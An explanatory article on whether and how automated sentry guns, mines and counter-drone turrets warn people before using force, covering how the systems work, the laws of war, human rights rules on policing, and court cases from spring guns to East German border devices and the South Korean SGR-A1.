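# Warning Before Force in Automated Sentry Guns, Mines and Counter-Drone Defences

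## What automated perimeter defences are, and the steps from detection to force

Automated perimeter defences are weapons that guard a defined space, such as a strip of border, an air base or the sky over a city. Sensors monitor the space, and software or a simple pressure plate detects whatever enters. The weapon can then use force against it, with or without a person deciding at that moment. Landmines worked this way long before computers. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces automatic air defence back to the Mark 56, which American engineers built during the Second World War. Newer systems connect a camera and a computer to a machine gun.

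Armed forces use the broader term "area-denial system" for any weapon or set of weapons that keeps people, vehicles or aircraft out of a defined space. The term describes only the purpose, so it covers both a minefield and a trench full of riflemen.

Not everyone who crosses a defended perimeter is an attacker. A farmer may be following a stray goat, or a soldier may be coming to surrender. Between the first sensor reading and the first shot, their survival depends on whether anyone warns them and leaves them time to respond, and on whether the weapon can stand down (return from a firing-ready state to a safe one).

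### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war (international humanitarian law), defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects one or more targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition, from its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, has wide support among states. After a person switches the weapon on, information from the surroundings triggers the force. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon fires when the readings fit a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. The person who switched it on therefore cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when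 or where.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones, because a simple mine reacts to weight or contact and nobody intervenes after it is laid. The ICRC excludes missiles that only steer themselves to a target a person has picked, and software that only advises a human commander.

The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), its 2023 directive covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon still counts if someone at a screen can stop it. According to the extract published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think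 tank, the directive also applies to non-lethal force.

### Four families

**Sentry guns** are fixed or mounted turrets that automatically detect and track targets, chiefly people. Lawyers who study them sometimes use the term "sentry-AWS" for an autonomous weapon that controls a boundary, secures a perimeter or denies access to an area. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a notice from RULAC, a project on the law of armed conflict, uses the term this way. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted only three models of sentry gun in 2017. South Korean firms made two, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, and an Israeli firm made the third, the Sentry Tech, which Israeli forces used along the Gaza border. All three combined ordinary and infrared cameras.

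**Mines** lie on or under the ground, or in the water, until a person, vehicle or ship sets them off by touching them or coming near. A smart mine also has sensors, a communication link or a timer, so it can tell targets apart, receive a signal to switch off, or disable itself.

**Counter-drone systems** find small unmanned aircraft and jam them or shoot them down. Ukraine has put twelve machine-gun turrets in Kyiv, some of them on bridges, to shoot down Russia's new jet-powered drones. The turrets aim with optical sensors and artificial intelligence and have a range of a little over one kilometre, as Ayobami (2026) reported in October in *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*. The air force's spokesman said they need favourable conditions and a suitable angle of approach, and are one layer of a larger defence. The US Marine Corps has chosen a similar American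 system called Bullfrog, its maker, Allen Control Systems, announced on 20 July 2026, according to Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*. Bullfrog is a 300-pound robotic mount for a standard machine gun, with an effective range of 800 metres. Its appeal is that it avoids using missiles that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars against cheap drones. The maker says a Bullfrog kill can cost as little as ten dollars.

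**Close-in air-defence guns** protect a ship or base against missiles, rockets and aircraft that have got past its other defences. The best known is the American Phalanx, which is directed by radar. These guns belong to a much larger group of automatic air-defence systems that also includes long-range missile batteries. At least 89 countries owned systems from this larger group in 2017.

### The six steps

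An army that wants to give people a chance to avoid lethal force at its perimeter sets up a graduated response, a fixed order of steps from warning to lethal force, each taken only if the previous one has failed or there is no time for it. Soldiers usually call this escalation of force. Including the sensing that must come first, the sequence has six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
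|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Raw signals: heat, movement, a radar echo, weight on a plate | A contact: something is there, at a known place and perhaps on a known course |
| 2. Classify | The contact and the stored target profile | A match or no match; with several contacts, an order of priority |
| 3. Warn | A match, and a rule on whom to warn and how | A spoken order, a light, a siren or a radio call |
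| 4. Wait for a response | A time limit or a line on the ground, and continued tracking | An observed reaction: the person stops, turns back, surrenders or keeps coming |
| 5. Escalate | That reaction, and a rule on what follows it | A stronger measure, such as a last warning, a warning shot or non-lethal force |
| 6. Fire or stand down | Everything so far and, in some systems, a human's approval | Lethal force, or a return to the safe state |

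Few weapons go through all six steps. A plain mine goes straight from the first to the last. When a foot presses the plate, the charge explodes, with no separate classification, warning, wait or escalation in between. The weight that sets it off is a kind of target profile, but a shepherd can meet it as easily as a soldier can.

Close-in guns classify a target but do not warn it before firing. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Phalanx's control computer checks whether an airborne object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the point under defence, and whether its speed lies between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. The gun engages only objects that pass all three checks. No step gives the target a chance to respond, which is reasonable when the object is a missile with nobody aboard.

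People are harder to classify than missiles. The recognition software in these weapons compares a target's signature with a stored template. This works tolerably for tanks, aircraft and submarines in clear weather against a plain background, but much worse in bad weather or cluttered scenes. Sentry guns were the only weapons in the 2017 survey with software designed to detect people. They used heat and motion, and could establish that a target was human but not whether it was a soldier or a civilian. Steps three and four can therefore help identify people as well as spare them, because how someone reacts to a challenge is evidence of who they are and what they want that the camera alone cannot provide.

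The number of steps possible between detection and force depends on the time available. The makers of the Super aEgis II claim that it can pick out a person 2.2 kilometres away at night, and that person would need more than 25 minutes to arrive at an ordinary walking pace. A jet drone at 500 kilometres an hour crosses the reach of a Kyiv turret in about seven seconds. Active protection systems, which shoot down anti-tank missiles just before they strike a vehicle, have even less time. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, and nobody can approve a shot or wait for a response to a warning that quickly. Lack of time can excuse firing on a missile without warning, but it is a poor excuse for firing without warning on someone who has been walking towards the fence in plain view. If a sensor first picks the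 person up at fifty metres, in fog, there is much less time to warn them.

### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch set out three arrangements for who controls the last of the six steps, and most writers on the subject have used them since.

With a human *in* the loop, the weapon fires only on a person's command. In the current Bullfrog system, for example, software detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator, who decides whether to approve the shot. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* includes the criticism that this reduces human oversight to one decision, perhaps made under pressure and based largely on what the software shows on the screen.

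With a human *on* the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Close-in guns such as the Phalanx probably work this way by default. Boulanin and Verbruggen infer this from the guns' role as a last defence, because too few rules of engagement are published to confirm it.

With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises in real time. The plain mine is the everyday case.

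Some weapons let the user choose the mode. The Super aEgis II has all three, and its manufacturer told the BBC in 2015 that every customer had set it to require human approval. This setting also determines whether the gun is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. It is not one while a person must approve each shot, because a human is still selecting the target, but it becomes one if that requirement is removed. It can be hard to tell from outside which mode a weapon is using. Ukraine's air force spokesman told reporters that the Kyiv turrets "eliminate the human factor", which could mean automatic aiming or automatic firing.

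Figures from 2017 are old but show the rough proportions. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that, of 154 military systems with some automatic targeting, 50 only advised a human operator and 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. They could not tell which of these applied to another 31. Nearly all the rest were unarmed.

Human control over a weapon does not guarantee that an intruder gets a warning, since an operator can approve a shot at someone who has heard nothing. A gun with no supervisor can also play a recorded challenge before it fires.

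### Three kinds of warning

Three different kinds of warning can precede force. A *standing warning* is in place all the time and addresses nobody in particular: signs along a fence, the marked edge of a minefield, a danger zone on a published chart. A fence is both a warning and a physical barrier. A *general warning* goes to a whole population before an operation, by leaflet, broadcast or text message, and typically tells people to leave an area. This kind most readily fits the duty in the laws of war to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. An *individual challenge* addresses the particular person or aircraft approaching. For instance, a Sentry Tech operator sees the intruder on video and speaks through audio equipment on the gun.

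Only the individual challenge is step three of the sequence. Signs and leaflets, if they work, warn people before any sensor has detected them, so nobody waits for or observes a reaction. An army can therefore put up every sign the rules require and still have a gun that fires at first detection.

### How armies use these weapons now

The ICRC describes current use of autonomous weapons as fairly restrained. Armies typically use them only against what the law calls military objectives by nature, meaning objects such as missiles, radars and warships that are military regardless of how they are being used. Most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. But armies have used mines far more freely, with results bad enough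 that states wrote treaties to ban or restrict them.

This is a description by specialists, and the ICRC gives no counts. It cites a 2015 working paper for the point that crews can call off a close-in gun or a tank's active protection system. The 2017 survey does support the description, because nearly all the weapons in it that could find and attack targets by themselves were defensive, and people supervised them. The ICRC adds that the limits do not remove the danger, because a person or object that nobody meant to attack can still match the profile, and an enemy in wartime will try to hack or deceive the sensors.

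The ICRC also lists the trends that are loosening these limits: the rapid spread of artificial intelligence into targeting, work on swarms, growing autonomy in weapons generally, and use against more kinds of targets and in more situations, including by "offensive" weapons that circle over an area looking for something to strike. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a short advocacy paper the ICRC published in June 2026, describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast.

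Perimeter defences show the loosening in small ways. The Kyiv turrets fire only at drones, so they stay within the limit to military objects, but they stand in a capital city, where keeping civilians away is hardly possible. Bullfrog's maker sells it for use against drones, yet the company's own footage shows it switching from aircraft to ground targets. The company has confirmed to reporters that the gun can identify and target people, but says software protections prevent it from engaging them without human oversight. A software setting and the owner's policy keep such a gun within present practice, though its hardware would allow more.

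US defence department (DoD) rules that predate the 2023 directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend manned installations against sudden or massed attacks, but did not let them select humans as targets. Whether international rules will set a similar limit is now in doubt. Governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, and earlier drafts of their text restricted the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The July 2026 draft dropped that restriction and does not ban weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects to both gaps and proposes wording to fill them. The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not run a serious risk of striking civilians,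 or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

On 21 November 2026, the governments agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. According to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), most wanted it to be legally binding, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

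## When international law requires a warning

States have not yet agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons, so the rules on warnings are the ones they wrote for soldiers and police officers. The laws of war govern fighting in an armed conflict. International human rights law protects the right to life at all times and sets the rules for policing and border control. Both require warnings in some situations, but they protect different people. Either can apply to a gun on a fence, depending on who is approaching and why.

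### Warnings in armed conflict

The wartime rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(c), an attacker must give "effective advance warning" of attacks that "may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit". States adopted the article by 90 votes to none, with four abstentions. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they have essentially the same duty under customary law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law obliges them. The ICRC's online casebook entry *Warning* pairs the article with Rule 20 of the organisation's study of customary law. That study extends the rule to civil wars.

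*Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) explains in detail how the duty to warn works. Both writers served as lawyers in the Israeli military, and their article defends Israel's warnings in Lebanon and Gaza against criticism from United Nations investigators. Their reading of the law tends to favour the attacker, although the manuals of several other armies support their basic points.

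The duty exists to let civilians take shelter or leave. An attacker therefore owes no warning where no civilians are at risk, and Britain's military manual states the same rule. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman also read "may affect" to mean only death or injury, not property damage or a power cut. Armies sometimes warn enemy troops, usually to persuade them to surrender, but the law does not require it. Defenders need not challenge an enemy soldier crawling towards the wire or invite him to surrender, but they may not attack him if he does surrender.

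Under the Protocol, violence against an enemy counts as an attack even when it is defensive, so the rules on attacks apply to a turret that shoots at a raiding party.

Article 57(2)(c) does not quite fit the case of a civilian who walks up to the fence. The drafters had in mind an attack on a lawful target, such as a weapons store, with civilians close enough to be hurt. When the gun is aimed at a farmer at the fence, she is the target herself. The law forbids attacking her, with or without a warning, unless she is taking a direct part in the fighting. Her main protection is a different part of Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is lawful, and a shouted challenge is one of the easiest ways to do that.

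Challenging a person will not always reveal whether he may lawfully be attacked. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he steals for his own profit, but if he steals to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he is taking part in hostilities. The two thieves would look the same on a thermal camera, and both might run when a loudspeaker came on. Where there is doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian.

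How much doubt should stop an attack is a matter of judgment. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught law at the US Naval War College and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, argue that an attack should stop when a reasonable attacker would hesitate, and that a reasonable attacker will accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet sector. They add that an unmanned weapon has no life to lose, so its owner could set it to hold fire until somebody shoots at it. They take their example of a useful warning from computer security, where a system that detects an intruder in its software could tell the intruder to stop. An intruder who continues is more likely to be an enemy acting on purpose. The same reasoning applies to a person at a fence, as long as that person has heard and understood the order.

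### What makes a warning effective, and what excuses its absence

There is no formula for an effective warning. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman assess its timing, recipients, content and method in light of what the attacker could know at the time. A warning can therefore be legally effective even if it saves no one.

Two examples show how much depends on timing. In 1999 NATO bombed the television and radio station in Belgrade. Yugoslav authorities had apparently received a warning eleven days earlier, and staff had left the building, but by the night of the attack they had gone back in, believing the danger was over. Ten years later, according to an official Israeli account, Israeli forces telephoned the residents of a group of buildings in Gaza that held a weapons store, then fired light rounds as a warning 13 minutes and 9 minutes before the strike. A surveillance team saw a group of people leave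 and concluded that the buildings were empty, but one family had stayed inside, and the strike killed them.

Signs along a perimeter have a problem somewhat similar to the one in Belgrade, because people who have walked past a danger sign for ten years without hearing a shot may stop believing it.

The law on who should receive a warning has changed. Under the Brussels Declaration of 1874 and the Hague Regulations of 1907, commanders were to warn the enemy's authorities. Armies now usually warn civilians directly, and a warning to officials is enough only if those officials can reach the people in danger. The warning must be in a language those people understand and specific enough for them to act on.

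There is disagreement about how specific a warning must be. After the Gaza operation of 2008–9, a United Nations mission led by Richard Goldstone said that a warning should explain clearly what civilians must do to avoid harm and, as far as possible, where the attack will come and where they can find safety. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman reply that no military manual contains such a duty. The US Army's legal handbook accepts general warnings by leaflet or broadcast that give no time or place. The mission also objected to warning shots on roofs, which it regarded as a form of attack rather than a warning. The two lawyers defend these shots, arguing in part that police forces fire warning shots too. The dispute over warning shots matters for turrets because a gun without a loudspeaker can warn only by firing.

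By any of these standards, a line of clear signs in the local language probably gives civilians an effective general warning that the strip ahead is dangerous. The signs do not change the status of anyone who goes past them, so in war a notice that anyone crossing the line will be shot gives nobody permission to shoot. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a humanitarian organisation's guide to the rule, stresses that attackers cannot use a warning to justify targeting civilians who stayed. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman agree, although they read the duty more narrowly than humanitarian groups do on most other points.

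The words "unless circumstances do not permit" leave room for exceptions, and Sharvit Baruch and Neuman sort the usual ones into four kinds.

- **Surprise.** A warning would seriously compromise the mission. In 2006 Israel bombed long-range rockets stored mostly in residential buildings in Lebanon without any warning, because Hezbollah would have moved them. Mere convenience is not enough.
- **Safety of the attacking forces.** A warning would give the enemy time to prepare. Here the lawyers think a lower level of risk is enough than for surprise.
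- **Speed.** Troops are already under fire, or the target is a rocket about to launch.
- **Impossibility.** The attacker has no means of reaching the people at risk.

An attacker who cannot name the target building without losing secrecy may still be able to give a general warning to stay away from weapons stores. Even an excused failure to warn counts in the proportionality test, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack may therefore be unlawful if the lack of a warning means more civilians will be present.

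Most of these excuses are weak when a perimeter defence faces people on foot. Such a defence seldom depends on surprise, since its owner usually wants people to know that they should keep away. Nobody sits inside the turret, so the safety argument has to rest on danger to the people behind it, or on the risk that a light or a voice will reveal the gun's position. It is hard to argue that warning someone within earshot is impossible. The need for speed is a real excuse when the sensors detect the intruder late or an assault has already begun.

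### When an autonomous attack begins

A warning has to come *in advance* of an attack, so it matters when the attack starts. The start is obvious with a rifle, but if somebody switches on a turret at dusk and it fires at three in the morning, lawyers disagree about whether the attack began at dusk or only when the turret selected a person to shoot.

In a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, the ICRC argues that each engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that began when a human activated the weapon. Its first reason is that only humans can make the judgments the laws of war require, and with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. It also cites the 1996 protocol on mines as a precedent. Under that protocol, several rules that normally apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay a mine rather than when somebody steps on it.

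When switching on the weapon, the commander therefore has to be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, whoever sets it off, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The commander also has to allow for changes that a person could reasonably foresee, such as villagers returning to a field at harvest time.

Under the ICRC's timing, the advance warning would seem to have to be in place before activation, as signs, broadcasts or visits to nearby villages, because a spoken warning from the gun comes after the attack has legally begun. The spoken warning could still help attackers meet other duties. They must call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one, and a frightened reply may make that apparent. If the gun needs an operator's approval for each shot, the human decision comes just before firing, so a spoken warning can still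 come before the attack.

The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack starts. Schmitt and Thurnher reach a similar conclusion to the ICRC's without fixing the legal start of an attack. They call the commander's order to send the weapon into battle the decisive moment for human judgment. They add that this decision generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a human last programmed the weapon, because the pattern of life in the area may have changed. For example, a turret that an officer sets up in winter, when the fields are empty, may be a bad choice by spring, when people may be working in them.

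The ICRC also argues that an army cannot excuse a failure to warn by pointing out that its weapon is too fast or has no means of warning anyone. Feasible precautions include those that would have been possible with a different weapon or method. If another choice was feasible and would have allowed an effective warning or a human intervention, the rules "may require" the army to make that choice. Having a technical safeguard, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, is not enough by itself to satisfy the duty of precaution. By the same reasoning, an army could not meet its duty just by fitting a recorded message to a turret.

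One could reply that feasibility depends on what the garrison's crew could do that night with the turret they had. The text gives this reply some support, because Article 57(2)(c) excuses an attacker when "circumstances" prevent a warning, and that wording does not exclude the properties of the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher's standard of feasibility would also suit this reply. Under it, an attacker must accept more risk for the sake of civilians only if a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would. The risk to the weapon itself and the needs of operations elsewhere both count.

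But Schmitt and Thurnher do not take the argument that far. Article 57 separately obliges attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, and they regard this duty as the key to the controversy. They conclude that an army may lawfully use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available system would achieve the same aim with less harm to civilians. This is close to the ICRC's position, and the remaining disagreement is over how hard an army must look for an alternative. Schmitt and Thurnher excuse an army from looking if the other system is not readily available, is less likely to succeed or puts its operator at significant risk.

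The ICRC's reading is stronger where the target is a person on foot. If an army could use the limits of its own equipment as an excuse, it could escape the duty to warn by buying guns without loudspeakers. At a fence, the alternatives are also cheap, and include a loudspeaker, a light, or a setting that makes the gun wait for an operator. Against incoming missiles, a slower weapon that allowed a warning would usually be useless, and neither reading would require an army to use one.

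### Warnings in policing and border control

Outside combat, the main text on police warnings is Principle 10 of the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a United Nations congress on crime prevention adopted in 1990. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but courts and human rights bodies use them to decide when a killing by the state is arbitrary. The principles also cover soldiers and border guards who exercise police powers.

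Under Principle 10, officers who are about to use firearms must identify themselves, give a clear warning that they intend to shoot, and leave enough time for the person to respond. They may omit the warning if it would put them unduly at risk, create a risk of death or serious harm to others, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless in the circumstances. For example, an officer does not have to warn a gunman who is already shooting.

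Unlike the wartime rule, this one protects the person who might be shot, whether a smuggler, a deserter or a lost hiker. The duty to warn also comes on top of a stricter condition. Under Principle 9, officers may use firearms against people only for a few purposes, chiefly to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Shooting a trespasser who threatens nobody is unlawful even after a warning, so a border guard who shouts "Halt or I fire" often has no right to fire.

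Principle 10's exceptions to the duty to warn are hard to apply to an unmanned turret. The first protects officers, but no officer is facing the intruder. If only the turret is at risk, there is no threat to life, so Principle 9 gives no ground for lethal fire, with or without a warning. The exceptions become relevant when the intruder is about to shoot a guard or a bystander.

Under the rules for policing, any use of force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be the last resort. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would fail each of these tests. They could miss the cues in a voice or a face that an officer uses to tell whether a threat is real, they could not judge how much force a new situation calls for, and they could not talk a person down. The report adds that somebody who faces a machine may not know how to behave,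 and may show fear or agitation that the machine then classes as a threat. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign to ban these weapons, and its report is advocacy, but it follows the policing rules closely.

The claim about talking is the least secure. The report said a weapon was unlikely to be able to defuse a standoff as a person can, but language models now hold fluent conversations, and an operator can also speak through the turret. The point about behaviour is harder to answer because it does not depend on software quality. A warning is useful only if the person knows what response will count as obeying, and few people have ever surrendered to a sentry gun.

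*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) examines autonomous weapons that guard a perimeter. Brehm argues that the laws of war are never the only law that applies to these weapons, and often not the main one. Even during an armed conflict, some uses of force are part of the fighting and others are law enforcement, and human rights law continues to apply except where the laws of war displace it.

Brehm's central distinction is between categorical and individual force. The laws of war sometimes allow soldiers to attack people because they belong to a category, such as enemy combatants, which leaves some lawful scope for autonomous weapons. Human rights law generally requires a reason specific to the person at the time force is used, but a target profile can only describe a category. Brehm concludes that the lawful scope for such weapons under human rights law is extremely limited, and that outside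 hostilities a human must be personally and actively engaged in every use of force. Even during hostilities, she asks for active human control over each attack, with limits in space and time.

On this view, a recorded challenge followed by automatic fire would be unlawful in peacetime even if the intruder heard every word, because nobody has decided that this person's conduct justifies force. This is a scholar's reading, and states have not adopted it as a rule in those words, but it follows naturally from Principles 9 and 10, which assume throughout that an officer is deciding whether to shoot.

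Human rights courts also judge the use of force in armed conflicts. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), which the ICRC's casebook lists in its entry on warnings, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life when its aircraft bombed a crowded village in Chechnya. The judges considered, among other things, whether the army had warned the villagers and given them time to leave.

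### Self-firing guns, minefields and spring guns in court

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with automatic weapons at a boundary several times. *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) concerned the border between East and West Germany, where East Germany had posted armed guards, laid mines and fitted the fence with devices that fired metal fragments along it when someone disturbed a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted two former defence chiefs and Egon Krenz, East Germany's last Communist leader, of homicide for their part in running this system. The three men complained to the Court that their acts had been lawful in East Germany at the time and that the convictions therefore punished them retroactively.

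The court rejected the complaint unanimously. It held that East Germany had flagrantly breached rights in its own constitution by using mines and automatic-fire systems, which had an automatic and indiscriminate effect, and by ordering guards to protect the border at all costs. The practice also violated the country's international obligations. The killings had protected nobody from violence, since the victims were only trying to leave. East Germany's 1982 border law normally required guards to shout or fire a warning shot before shooting at anyone, but a device triggered by a tripwire could do neither.

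The case is strong authority against automatic lethal force at a peacetime border, but the decision was not based on a failure to warn. Almost everyone who approached that border knew it was deadly, yet the killings were still unlawful.

Two Turkish cases dealt more directly with signs and fences. In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), a nine-year-old boy grazing animals stepped on a mine that the security forces had laid near a gendarmerie post. Barbed wire and warning signs surrounded the minefield. The court still found a violation of the right to life, because the mines lay in pasture and the widely spaced strands of wire could not keep children out. In *Sarıhan v. Turkey* (2016), a mine in a military zone badly injured another young shepherd. The court found no violation, accepting that the authorities had done enough to close off and mark the area and inform local people.

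Under the two judgments, whether a standing warning is adequate depends on who is likely to come. Where herders bring their children, a sign that an adult would understand is not enough, and the fence has to keep people out. The court did not approve of killing trespassers in either judgment. It treated the mines as a hazard that the state had created and had to keep people away from, much as it would treat an unfenced firing range. Even with a good fence, a state that sets up a turret to shoot whoever crosses the line is closer to the East German case.

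English judges had argued over notice two centuries earlier, when landowners set spring guns, which a trespasser fired by walking into a wire. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man who went into a wood to gather nuts knew that it contained spring guns, though not where. The Court of King's Bench held that he could not recover damages for his wound because he had knowingly taken the risk. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the owner of a walled garden near Bristol had lost valuable flowers to thieves and set a gun without putting up a notice, because he wanted to catch the culprit. The gun wounded a youth who climbed the wall in daylight to retrieve a neighbour's stray peahen. The Court of Common Pleas held the owner liable. The two cases were decided differently because of notice. An Act of 1827 had made it a crime to set such guns with intent to kill or seriously injure, even with notice, except to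 protect a house at night. The Act did not apply in *Bird* because the youth was injured in 1825.

### One turret and one intruder, in war and in peace

Suppose a turret guards an ammunition depot a few kilometres from a border. It has a thermal camera, a loudspeaker and a machine gun, and an operator must approve each shot. Signs in the local language hang on the depot's fence. At two in the morning, the camera detects one person 600 metres from the fence, walking towards it at five kilometres an hour and carrying something long that might be a rifle or a spade. The person will reach the fence in just over seven minutes.

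In wartime, the operator must first determine whether the army may attack the approaching person. If a patrol has already identified the person as an enemy soldier, the operator may fire at 600 metres without warning, provided that the soldier is not surrendering and the shot would not endanger civilians nearby. If the person has not been identified, the operator must do what is feasible to find out who they are. With seven minutes and a loudspeaker, that includes waiting until the person is close enough to hear and then calling out, so firing in the first minute would be hard to justify. If the person ignores the challenge and runs at the fence with the object raised, a reasonable attacker might fire, more readily if the depot has been attacked that week than if the sector has been quiet for a year. If a raid is already under way and shots are coming from the person's direction, the operator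 may not have to issue a challenge.

In peacetime, what a person is doing matters much more than who they are. An operator guarding an ammunition depot may not shoot a thief to protect the ammunition, even if the operator is certain that the thief has robbed the depot twice before. The lawful response is to call out, switch on the lights and send guards to make an arrest. A person who ignores every order, climbs the fence and runs towards the ammunition store is still not a lawful target. The person becomes one if they aim a rifle at a guard, or if there is good reason to think they are about to blow up the store with people close by. Even then, the operator must identify the guards, warn that they will shoot and allow time to respond, unless the delay would get somebody killed.

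Suppose the commander switches the turret to fire by itself. In wartime, on the ICRC's reading, the attack begins at that moment, and the commander is responsible for everyone who might walk into the strip until morning. The signs must be up, and any warning about the depot must have reached the nearby villages, before the commander makes the switch. In peacetime, Brehm's standard prohibits automatic firing altogether.

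Both situations can arise on the same night. Local people may still steal scrap metal from a country's depots while it is at war, and on Brehm's account the policing rules apply to a thief who has no part in the fighting. If a raider came to the fence and a thief came two hours later, the operator would have to apply the laws of war to the raider and Principle 10 to the thief, though the two would look much the same on the screen.

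## Sentry guns: how they challenge an intruder and when they fire

The turret at the imaginary depot has real counterparts. Enough has been published about Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1, Rafael's Sentry Tech and DoDAAM's Super aEgis II to trace how each gun goes from detecting an intruder to firing. Most of this information comes from the makers, defence magazines and reporters whom an army let in for a day. The accounts conflict on basic points, including whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself.

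### The SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun for the South Korean government to use on the border with North Korea. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* explains that patrols take many soldiers and that South Korea's birth rate was falling. The border runs through the demilitarized zone (DMZ), a strip four kilometres wide that has separated the two countries since the armistice of 1953.

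*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists the gun's sensors as three low-light cameras with heat and motion detectors. They can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. The machine gun's range is only about 800 metres, so the cameras can see an intruder well before the intruder is in range. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that pattern-recognition software distinguishes humans from animals and other objects.

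Beyond that, the classification is deliberately crude. Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. It then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. Like a password demanded by a human sentry, the code distinguishes a returning patrol from everyone else, but it can't distinguish a lost hiker from a North Korean commando because both would fail to give it.

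It is unclear who speaks the rest of the warning. Velez-Green writes that the robot itself can issue verbal warnings. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the robot alerts an operator, who takes control, watches the video and talks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment. Both accounts could be true if a recorded challenge comes first and a person then takes over.

The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that when South Korea's Commerce Ministry unveiled the gun, it said the robot could sound an alarm and fire either rubber bullets or a machine gun. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* describes the rubber bullets as a warning. They would give an operator an option between talking and killing, but only at close range, because rubber bullets become inaccurate after some tens of metres.

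### Could it fire by itself, and was it ever in the DMZ?

Velez-Green thinks that the SGR-A1 could select and shoot a target on its own, and that a nearby operator could only stop it. He relies partly on Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot was able to make that decision. He also cites a study that California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and several news outlets.

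Samsung denied that the gun could fire without a human. In 2007 the company told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Human Rights Watch (2012) had every reason to point out a fully autonomous gun, but it called the SGR-1 (another name for the same weapon) only a precursor to one and wrote that it fires if a human grants the command. Boulanin and Verbruggen agree, and add that each robot reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

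Yoo's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer who had built a gun that cannot fire without a human might say the same thing as a matter of principle. The news outlets may have been repeating one another. Samsung's denials are also weak evidence, since Velez-Green is right that neither the company nor the government could comfortably have admitted to an autonomous mode after the gun's bad press. The remaining evidence is coverage of a 2010 trial by Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* and Engadget, which both described humans as controlling the weapons. The SGR-A1 was therefore probably a human-in-the-loop gun in practice, but whether its software had another mode remains unresolved. The technical difference between the two modes may have been small, because a machine that already finds, tracks and aims at a person needs only one more signal to fire.

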